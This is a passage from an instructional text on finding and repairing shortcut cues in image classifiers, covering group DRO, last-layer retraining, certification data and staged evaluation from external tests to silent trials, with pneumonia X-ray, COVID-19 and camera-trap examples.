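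Everything these methods find is a hypothesis. Take the phone app that labels wheat leaves as "healthy" or "rust", and suppose a cluster of its maps has a hot spot along the lower edge. In the photographs, a thumb is holding the leaf there. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. **Check that the method responds to the model.** Run it on a second model trained on photographs without thumbs. If the maps highlight the thumb just as strongly, they are probably following the picture. This weakens the lead but doesn't clear the thumb.
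2. **Count the cue.** Mark thumbs in a random sample of training photographs with each label. If they appear in 70 of 100 rust pictures and 5 of 100 healthy ones, the app had a good opportunity to learn them. If they are equally common in both, a simple thumb shortcut is unlikely, though thumbs could still matter in combination with something else.
3. **Write down a prediction that could fail.** For example, "adding a thumb to a healthy leaf will raise its rust score". Agree on how large a rise would matter before anyone sees the results.
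4. **Change the cue on fresh cases.** Photograph new healthy leaves with and without a thumb and carry out the counterfactual test. The pictures that suggested the idea can't also confirm it.
5. **Change something similar.** Hold the same leaves with a wooden peg. If the peg raises the score as much as the thumb does, the cue is anything that covers the edge of the leaf, and removing thumbs from the training data would not be enough.
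6. **Keep the failures.** Record every suspect the team tested, including those it cleared. Otherwise a reader can't allow for the harmless ones that look guilty by chance.
7. **Search again.** Repeat the search on photographs without thumbs, because a strong cue can keep a weaker one out of sight.

If the thumb does raise the score, it joins the list of suspected cues as a confirmed one.

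## Repairing a shortcut and checking the repair

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the team can change the training data, change the model, restrict its use or stop using it. The choice depends mostly on whether the team can get examples in which the cue and the label disagree.

| Choice | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the missing combinations | Access to the scene or the patients, and time | The rare combinations exist and someone can record them |
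| Remove or randomise the cue | A way to edit the cue without damaging the evidence | The cue is separate from the object, like a printed tag or a compression setting |
| Reweight the groups | A record of the cue for every training image, and a fair number of exceptions | Nobody can collect more data, but the exceptions are varied |
| Retrain the last layer | Access to the network, and a small balanced set of held-out images | The network already represents the intended feature |
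| Narrow the permitted use | A way to recognise and reject the excluded inputs | Users can see and control the cue |
| Abandon the model | Another way of doing the job | Without the cue, the model does no better than something cheaper |

Collecting more data is usually the best repair, because it supplies information that the original dataset lacked. Suppose the wheat-leaf app has 1,000 training photographs for each label, and a thumb appears in 700 of the rust photographs but only 50 of the healthy ones. Adding 650 photographs of healthy leaves with thumbs and 650 of rusty leaves without them would give each label 700 photographs with a thumb and 950 without.

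That plan can fail because every picture with a thumb in the new batch is labelled "healthy". If all the new pictures come from one phone, a network that recognises the phone can still use the thumb, with its meaning reversed. The photographer should therefore take some pictures of all four combinations of thumb and health.

Discarding pictures until the groups are equal avoids having to collect more, but it would leave 50 in each group, or 200 of the original 2,000. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that choosing a less biased subset does not reliably produce a more robust classifier.

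Removing a cue from the training images works only if the team also removes it from the images the classifier is later used on. A classifier trained without thumbs may give unpredictable results on an image that contains one. Randomising the cue is often safer. For example, the team can paste thumbs into training images at the same rate for both labels, so that the classifier is trained on thumbs but they don't help it predict the label.

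Narrowing a classifier's permitted use is a quick repair but easy to do badly. If surgical ink misleads a melanoma classifier, its makers could restrict it to unmarked skin, but a warning in the manual is weak protection in a busy clinic, so the software should also reject marked images.

Abandoning a classifier deserves more consideration than it usually gets, because reweighting the training data can't strengthen a very weak signal. The COVID-19 sound classifier scored about 0.6 even after training on data in which symptoms no longer predicted infection.

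### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the images, so rare groups have little effect on it. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images (1.2%) show waterbirds on land.

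Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the worst case:

minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Training on only the worst group at each step tends to be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues use a gradual version:

1. Give every group the same importance, with the importances adding up to 1.
2. Measure the loss on some examples from a group.
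3. Multiply that group's importance by e^(step size × loss), then rescale all the importances so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network's weights as usual, but scale the update by the group's importance.
5. Repeat with further examples.

If one of four groups has a loss of 2, the others have a loss of 0.1, and the step size is 0.1, then ten updates for each group raise the high-loss group's importance from 25% to 69%. As its loss falls, the other groups regain influence.

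Group DRO is less effective when networks memorise their training images. With standard settings, the networks fitted every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had almost nothing to correct. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods performed similarly in general, although their figures for Waterbirds are 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ordinary training.

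The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting every training example, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights. On Waterbirds, making the usual penalty 10,000 times stronger raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% with group DRO but lowered it to 21.3% with ordinary training, which now fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Using a stronger penalty without group DRO can therefore reduce worst-group accuracy.

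Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. This adds 0.134C for a group of 56 and 0.017C for a group of 3,500, so training gives more weight to the small group. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

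### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs a record of the cue for every training image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting, which needs it only for a smaller held-out set:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data, ignoring the groups.
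2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label, and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out data, keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random draws, and average the resulting weights.

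This repair can work only if the network has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks trained on Waterbirds on the same bird images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original images to 93.7%. For a network whose training data included no birds on mismatched backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

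Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have started with good features for birds. Networks without pretraining gave similar results on collages of two pictures, except when a simple digit always agreed with the label and the other half of the collage was a photograph of a car or truck. In that case, the new last layer could not recover the photograph's information well, because it can use only features the network has already learned.

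The original results on Waterbirds made both methods standard points of comparison:

| Study | Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Equal sampling from every group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.1% | 74.9% |
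| Kirichenko and colleagues | Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The two baselines differ by 11 points, so comparing the methods by how much each improved on its own baseline would be a mistake. Equal sampling, which takes a line or two of code, achieved most of the gain on Waterbirds. But on a language task in the same study, it did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

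*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines last-layer retraining on realistic medical data and concludes that it can raise worst-group accuracy but is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

### What held up in 2026

Waterbirds is a fairly easy test because it has enough recorded exceptions to work with. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested five repairs under much harsher conditions. It used five datasets: synthetic squares, smiling faces with a watermark, hair colour with gender as the cue, tissue slides from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles whose size is the cue. Every dataset except the follicles came in two versions, making nine tests in total. In the eight tests without follicles, each rare group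 had only eight training images and two validation images (held-out images for choosing between settings).

Three of the methods, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD, were new to this kind of comparison. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) generates altered images that change the classifier's answer and asks a teacher whether the true label has changed too. The last two columns of the table below show results averaged over all nine tests, using correct group labels.

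| Method | How it repairs the model | Labelling it needs | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Refits the last layer on balanced data | Groups, for a balanced subset | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Trains on the worst case | Groups, for every image | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the features | The cue, for a representative subset | 75.2% | 47.9% |
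| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | The cue, for a representative subset | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds generated images in which only the cue changed | No groups, but a teacher to judge the images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five methods helped on average, but none came close to the worst-group accuracies of about 90% on Waterbirds. CFKD had the highest mean accuracy in six of the nine tests, but on one version of the tissue slides it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not explain the drop.

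The ranking is less reliable than it looks in the table. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on images the network had already trained on, usually just 32 of them. Kirichenko and colleagues had advised against refitting on training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. Group DRO also started from a trained network instead of training one from scratch. CFKD had the considerable advantage of a teacher model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender had also helped develop CFKD.

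Last-layer retraining did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the highest of the five methods. The study is therefore better evidence about how much these repairs depend on exceptions than about which repair is best.

Delzer and Bender tried to produce the group labels with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, but obtained usable labels in only five of the nine tests. Even then, in one version of the smiling faces, only six of the 30 images SpRAy put in a rare group belonged there. On some datasets it picked out other features instead, such as a black bar across a few tissue slides. Anyone planning one of these repairs should probably allow time for labelling by hand.

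### When one cue replaces another

Each of those datasets had only one designated shortcut cue. Real data usually has several, and suppressing one can make a classifier rely more on another.

The UrbanCars dataset was made to study how repairing one shortcut can leave another in place. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes it as having 8,000 training images, with the background matching the type of car 95% of the time. Suppose a second object in the picture matches the car equally often, independently of the background. Balancing the backgrounds doesn't change how often the object matches the car, so a classifier that looks only at the object will be 95% accurate for every combination of car and background. Its worst-group accuracy across those combinations will look excellent, even though it still relies on a shortcut.

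Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that repairs aimed at one shortcut increased reliance on others in UrbanCars and ImageNet. Earlier researchers had mostly missed this problem because they assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut.

More recent results on UrbanCars are mixed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compared several methods, and the table below shows some of them. The middle columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the cues conflict with the car.

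| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| SPARE, with its original optimiser | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3% |
| Sebra | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| Peel, with a hand-made list of cues | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

With Sebra, the loss from a conflicting background is less than half that of ordinary training, but the loss from a conflicting object is larger, which is the pattern substitution would produce. The evidence is weak, because the loss from a conflicting object varied by about 8 points across three training runs. ShortcutProbe and Peel reduced both losses, so substitution is avoidable. However, Peel was given a list of cues, and the benchmark was built around two known ones. A hospital's list is unlikely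 to be that complete.

The first row is the most important for test design. With ordinary training, the model loses about 10 points when either cue conflicts alone, but 61 when both do. When only one conflicts, the other still supports the right answer, so testing the cues one at a time would have badly underestimated the problem.

Stojnić and colleagues found that making trained networks less sensitive to JPEG settings also made them less sensitive to other invisible traces left by cameras and image software, rather than shifting their reliance to those traces. They added one linear layer after each network's features. They then alternated between training a second classifier to predict the JPEG settings from the layer's output and training the layer to prevent this while keeping its output close to the original features. Ordinary recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. On altered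 versions of ImageNet, many networks improved, but some that were less sensitive to the traces to begin with, such as DINOv2, sometimes got worse.

This probably doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, although Stojnić and colleagues say it does. JPEG compression, resizing and camera settings all leave fine pixel-level patterns, so a layer that suppresses one is likely to suppress the rest. A country road and a cow have no such pattern in common. Whether a repair spreads to other cues or backfires may depend on how much the cues share inside the network, and a team can't assume it will spread without testing.

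### Checking the repair

A repaired classifier is a new model, and the old test results no longer describe it. The check should cover at least the following:

1. Repeat the tests that confirmed the shortcut, with the same thresholds, on new images. For the wheat app, that means fresh leaves with and without a thumb.
2. Test every cue on the list of suspects, including those the old model ignored, and compare the results before and after the repair.
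3. Test pairs of cues that could plausibly conflict together. If there are too many, start with the repaired cue and each of the others.
4. Search again for unsuspected cues, since the replacement may not be on the list.
5. Measure what the repair cost, by group and by type of error, at the threshold people will use.
6. Run all of this on the exact copy that will go into use. Sebra's worst-group accuracy varied by about 12 points between training runs.

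The drop in average accuracy in step 5 can be substantial. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points, or 39 extra mistakes per 1,000 pictures with the usual mix of backgrounds. That drop is worth accepting only if the mix is likely to change. As with the other tests, the team should agree on an acceptable drop before seeing the results.

### Why the data that chose the repair can't certify it

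Teams often choose a repair's settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer to adjust, by trying many and keeping the version that scores best on validation data. The chosen version's score is then too high, because it was partly luck. Suppose 20 versions of a repair all have a true accuracy of 80% on the rare group, and a team tests each on 100 images. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 87% on those images but about 80% on new ones.

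The validation score can be worthless when very few validation images are exceptions to the shortcut. With two such images, the score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If errors are independent, a version of the classifier that is right on 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such versions, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right, and the team would record a perfect repair.

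Delzer and Bender repeatedly found that validation accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a repair method's settings. On one version of the hair-colour data, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied at the first layer, but test results were best at the sixth. When they used SpRAy's labels for the follicles, choosing a version of RR-ClArC at random would have been about as good as choosing by validation accuracy. Group DRO and last-layer retraining were less affected, probably because they have fewer settings to try.

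A team needs separate data for fitting the repair, choosing its settings and certifying the result. All three need examples from the rare groups, which may be scarce. If the team can collect only 150 photographs of healthy leaves that also show a thumb, it might use 50 to fit the repair and choose its settings, and keep 100 for certification. If the repaired classifier got 90 of those 100 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on this group would be 83% to 94%. Photographs of the same plant must stay in the same part of the split.

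The team can use the certification set to check a repair only once. If the repair fails and the team uses the result to adjust it, the set becomes validation data, and the next version needs to be tested on new leaves.

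## Evaluation in stages, from held-out data to supervised use

A repaired classifier that passes its certification test has still been tested only on data its developers chose. Staged evaluation removes the developers' control, first over where the data comes from, then over how it arrives, and finally over how people use the classifier's outputs. Later stages cost more and can do more harm, so it makes sense to run the stages in order and stop at the first failure.

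| Stage | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts it can miss | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Cues that vary within the original sources, if the team splits the results by group | Cues that match the label throughout those sources | Worst-group accuracy below the agreed minimum, or a pooled score far above the score within each source |
| External test | Cues tied to the original sites, devices or period | Cues that the new sources share | A confidence interval that extends below the agreed minimum |
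| Silent trial | Cues that change or disappear in the place of use | Cues that are part of local routine | A larger fall from the external result than agreed, or an implausible share of positive answers |
| Limited supervised use | Cues that users create or alter | Cues that cause only rare errors | A serious error that the human check missed, or users doing worse with the classifier than without it |
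| Controlled trial | Any shortcut that harms the outcome the trial measures | Cues that stay constant throughout the trial | Crossing a safety limit set in advance |

The team should write the limits in the last column before each stage begins, and someone other than the developers should approve the move to the next stage.

### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared internal and external tests on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

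| | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| X-rays with pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

They trained networks on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for external testing.

| Training data | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
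| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Pooling the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH made the classifier look much better than it was. When Zech and colleagues split the pooled test set by hospital, the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on those from NIH, both far below its score on the whole set.

The explanation is that the hospital alone predicts pneumonia. Imagine a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 79.9% of those without it. The AUC compares random pairs of one positive and one negative, and counts a tie as half:

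- In 73.1% of pairs (0.915 × 0.799), the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, so the rule is right.
- In 25.2% of pairs, both come from the same hospital, so they tie.
- In the other 1.7%, the positive comes from NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai, so the rule is wrong.

The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857, or equivalently (0.915 + 0.799)/2. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their pooled test set and got an AUC of 0.861.

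The same breakdown explains the network's overall AUC of 0.931. Pairs from a single hospital are only a quarter of the total, and the network's AUCs on those were 0.805 and 0.733. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ordered about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly, the same percentage as the hospital-only rule.

A patient's hospital helps predict their risk, but that information is useless to a doctor, who already knows which hospital they work in. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled set and 77% of those at Indiana.

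### How the network could recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have helped much, because the rest of the image also contained clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

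Using data from just one hospital would not have avoided the problem either. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's system stored its images with black and white reversed.

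The pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue, but none of this proves that it did. For better evidence, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The third column below gives the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated as before.

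| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, internal AUC | Network, AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital carried no information, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal score rose and the external one fell. A developer choosing by the internal score would have picked the last network, which did worst at Indiana.

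This experiment is more convincing than the original drop in score from 0.931 to 0.815 because its cohorts vary only the prevalence of pneumonia. The original drop could also reflect other differences between the hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. However, the experiment's external scores have wide, overlapping intervals, so the evidence that imbalance inflated the internal score is stronger than the evidence that it made the network worse elsewhere.

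Pooling may have been the right decision, since the pooled network scored highest of the three original networks at Indiana. The problem was its internal AUC, which was not credible.

### How many positive cases an external test needs

Only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the pooled network's AUC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885, about 15 times as wide as the interval for the internal test. Adding more healthy patients would hardly have narrowed it, because each positive case accounts for one thirty-ninth of the AUC however many healthy patients it is compared with.

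The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positives. Halving it would take about 156 positive cases, or some 15,000 X-rays at Indiana's prevalence. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 on either side would take nearly 500 positives and 47,000 X-rays. The test set can be smaller if it includes every positive case and a random sample of the negatives, because the AUC, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. The negatives must come from the same scanners and months as the positives, or the sampling will create a new cue.

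A small external test can give false reassurance. The network trained only on NIH data scored 0.750 internally and 0.725 at Indiana, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the interval for the Indiana score reached down to 0.644, so a fall of 0.1 is still possible. The pooled network caught 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases at its threshold, but the interval for that rate ran from 86.5% to 99.9%, so the network might miss anywhere from one case in a thousand to one in seven.

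The stopping rule should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. If a hospital requires an AUC of at least 0.80, a classifier with an AUC of 0.815 and a lower limit of 0.745 doesn't pass. The hospital should collect more cases before deciding.

### When the external data shares the shortcut

The COVID-19 classifier that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Some of the remaining performance probably also came from a shortcut rather than from signs of the disease.

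In both the original and the Spanish data, the shoulders tended to sit close to the upper border of COVID-19-positive X-rays. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, far more than when they pasted in random patches of the same size. A classifier that used the shoulders would have passed the external test for the wrong reason. Networks could also recognise at new hospitals whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and the beam's direction can depend on how ill the patient is.

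DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That seems likely, but "minority" is an inference, because they didn't measure how much of the external score came from positioning.

Results can also depend heavily on which external source a team chooses. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, trained networks to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. Training on German positives and American negatives gave an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A score that far below 0.5 suggests a cue for one class in the training data had become a cue for the other class in the new images.

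On one unseen American collection of COVID-19 X-rays, this network was right 68% of the time, while one trained on Spanish positives was right 88% of the time. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some cues carried over from the Spanish data to the American data. The second network could also have scored higher just by answering "COVID-19" more often, because every image in the collection was positive. An external test set therefore needs both positive and negative images, preferably from the same place.

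Failing an external test doesn't prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024), Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on 300 X-rays from one hospital, all taken with the same Fujifilm device. They then tested it on sets of 94 images that separated the effect of the hospital from that of the device.

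| Test images | Fall in AUC from the internal test |
|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream device | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric device | 0.335 (to about chance) |

The General Electric device converts X-ray exposure into pixel brightness by a different kind of curve from the other two. Since every training image came from the Fujifilm, the device could not have predicted the label. The classifier was fragile, but it wasn't using the device as a shortcut. The team therefore mainly needs images from more devices, since there's no misleading correlation to break. Whether a team notices this fragility can depend on luck in its choice of external data. Anyone who had tested only on the second hospital's Fujifilm would have seen a moderate drop and might have carried on.

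Before an external test, it is sensible to check which of the suspected cues the new data changes. For the wheat-leaf app, photographs from another country would probably change the background and the phones, but farmers there may also hold the leaf with a thumb. If they do, the external test can't show whether the app relies on the thumb, and the team needs a counterfactual test for that cue.

### Equal scores, different classifiers

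Even a well-chosen external test applies only to the trained copy of the classifier that was tested. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally good internal scores, so the rule each copy learns depends on chance. They distinguish this from the case where a model must use a shortcut, such as the surgical ink, to get the best score. Every copy that scores well will then use the ink and fail in the same way.

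They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, and then tested the copies on normal and degraded images:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies performed almost identically on normal images, but their performance varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Scores on the normal images were also a poor guide to which copies would do well on the degraded ones.

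D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of their final training. The AUC varied more between copies on photographs from a camera type that was not in the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera type did not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

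A team can check for this by training five or ten copies of the model and running each one on the external test. If they all fail in the same way, the training data is probably the cause. If their results vary widely, the team could keep the best copy, but would then need new external data to test it.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

Ecologists have the same problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that automatically photograph passing animals. Each takes thousands of pictures of one scene. If most of the deer pictures come from one clearing, a classifier can learn to recognize the clearing instead of the deer. A random split will put pictures of the same clearing in the test set, so the test may not reveal the shortcut.

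*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a classifier for the Canadian national parks that was right 95.6% of the time at the locations in its training data and 68.7% of the time at new ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for a ranger installing a camera at a new location. The background probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since new locations also differ in vegetation, camera angle and species mix.

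Developers can improve the internal test simply by splitting the data by camera location, just as medical teams should split theirs by patient, but they don't always do this. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that a detector for 31 classes missed only 0.17% of animals in its test. The paper also states that the test pictures came from the same pool as the training pictures and don't show how the detector would do at a new site, with a new camera or in another season.

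*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) shows a good way to run the external test. The researchers used three public collections that had supplied no training images, and compared file fingerprints to rule out exact copies. They also searched for near-copies and eliminated the 7,042 candidates they found by comparing pixels and looking at the pictures.

They also calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole camera sites instead of single photographs. This matters because a classifier tends to get photographs from the same camera right or wrong together. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, 200 from each of five cameras, and a tenth of the variation in errors is due to differences between cameras. The test is then about as precise as one with 48 independent photographs (1,000 divided by 1 + 199 × 0.1). The same correction applies to X-rays from a few scanners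 or a few patients.

A model can also be unreliable at a familiar location. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) compared models adapted to individual cameras with an unadapted general model. At 22 cameras, the adapted model was more than 5% worse. Poor image quality was the main reason at most of these. At the six worst, the test pictures looked very different from the training pictures, even though they came from the same camera.

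When a test changes the region, camera position and lighting at once, a failure gives little idea of what to fix. *SatoyamaCT* (2026) is a benchmark of Japanese farmland wildlife that separates these changes, along with the type of imaging, so a team can see which one causes the failure.

### The silent trial

Researchers usually clean, convert and select images before an external test, whereas in a silent trial the classifier receives live data exactly as it would in use. The people making the decisions don't see its answers, so its mistakes harm nobody. If doctors could see the output, it might influence their diagnoses, and the labels used to evaluate the classifier would then partly reflect its own answers.

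*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that uses ultrasound images to predict which babies with swollen kidneys will need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random internal test set, but 0.50 on 523 kidney images in a silent trial at the clinic. At the chosen threshold, it labelled every kidney in the trial as obstructed.

The team suspected three changes: the babies in the trial were younger, the obstruction was more often on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the network each baby's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The training images were JPEGs, while the clinic's were PNGs, a format that doesn't discard detail. Converting the clinic's images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.84.

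The dependence on file format may not have been a shortcut, since there is no sign that the format differed between healthy and obstructed kidneys in training. But tests on prepared data conceal this kind of dependence, and no radiologist would have thought to look for it. The age difference was a much more plausible medical explanation, but it turned out to explain little of the problem.

Kwong and colleagues added the first trial's images to the training set, retrained the classifier, and checked the fix in a second silent trial with 711 new images. The AUC was 0.92, but at the threshold the classifier still wrongly flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

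The subgroup results are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but only six of the obstructed images in that trial were of girls. By Wilson's method, six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 61%, or lower if several of the images came from the same child.

Some stopping rules for a silent trial don't need labels. If a team expects its classifier to flag at most half of the patients, ten flags in a row from different patients would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. A rule to stop after such a run could have caught the kidney classifier's failure on the first day or two.

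Other shortcuts go undetected in a silent trial because they are part of normal practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest drains as a cue for a collapsed lung. Treated patients have drains at almost every hospital, so neither an external test nor a silent trial that included every X-ray would detect the shortcut. To detect it, the trial has to score only X-rays taken before treatment, when the classifier would be useful.

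Published silent trials vary a lot in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual conditions. Silent trials had no formal guidelines, which the review's corresponding author calls "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

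Some recent guidance does treat the silent trial as a stage that a system must pass. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls for subgroup checks and stress tests at this stage, for example on images with severe metal artefacts, before the system moves on. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in the British health service that first ran silently. The hospital team used the results to choose the system's settings and write its safety case.

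### Limited supervised use

A silent trial can't show what happens when people see the software's outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about workload and reporting times, which hidden outputs can't change. It also applies to shortcuts, because users can change how often the cue appears. If skin clinic staff start marking the lesions they want the software to assess, and the software treats ink as a sign of cancer, it will produce more false alarms in use than it did in the silent trial.

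Supervised use should start with a few trained users, on cases where a mistake can be corrected. Each user records an answer before seeing the classifier's and may then change it, and the team keeps both versions. Suppose the classifier leads users to change 20 of 200 answers, 14 correctly and six incorrectly. The overall effect is good, but the team should look closely at the six incorrect changes. If five of them come from the same scanner, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut whose errors the users are now copying.

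*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends comparing clinicians' work with and without the software, including changed decisions, extra tests, reviewing time and errors with clinical consequences. It also recommends planning in advance for scans the software can't use. Without a plan, users may fall back on whatever answer appears on the screen.

Small trials like this can't detect rare errors. If nothing serious goes wrong in 300 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. Users may also become less careful as they come to trust the classifier, so their checks may become less effective over time.

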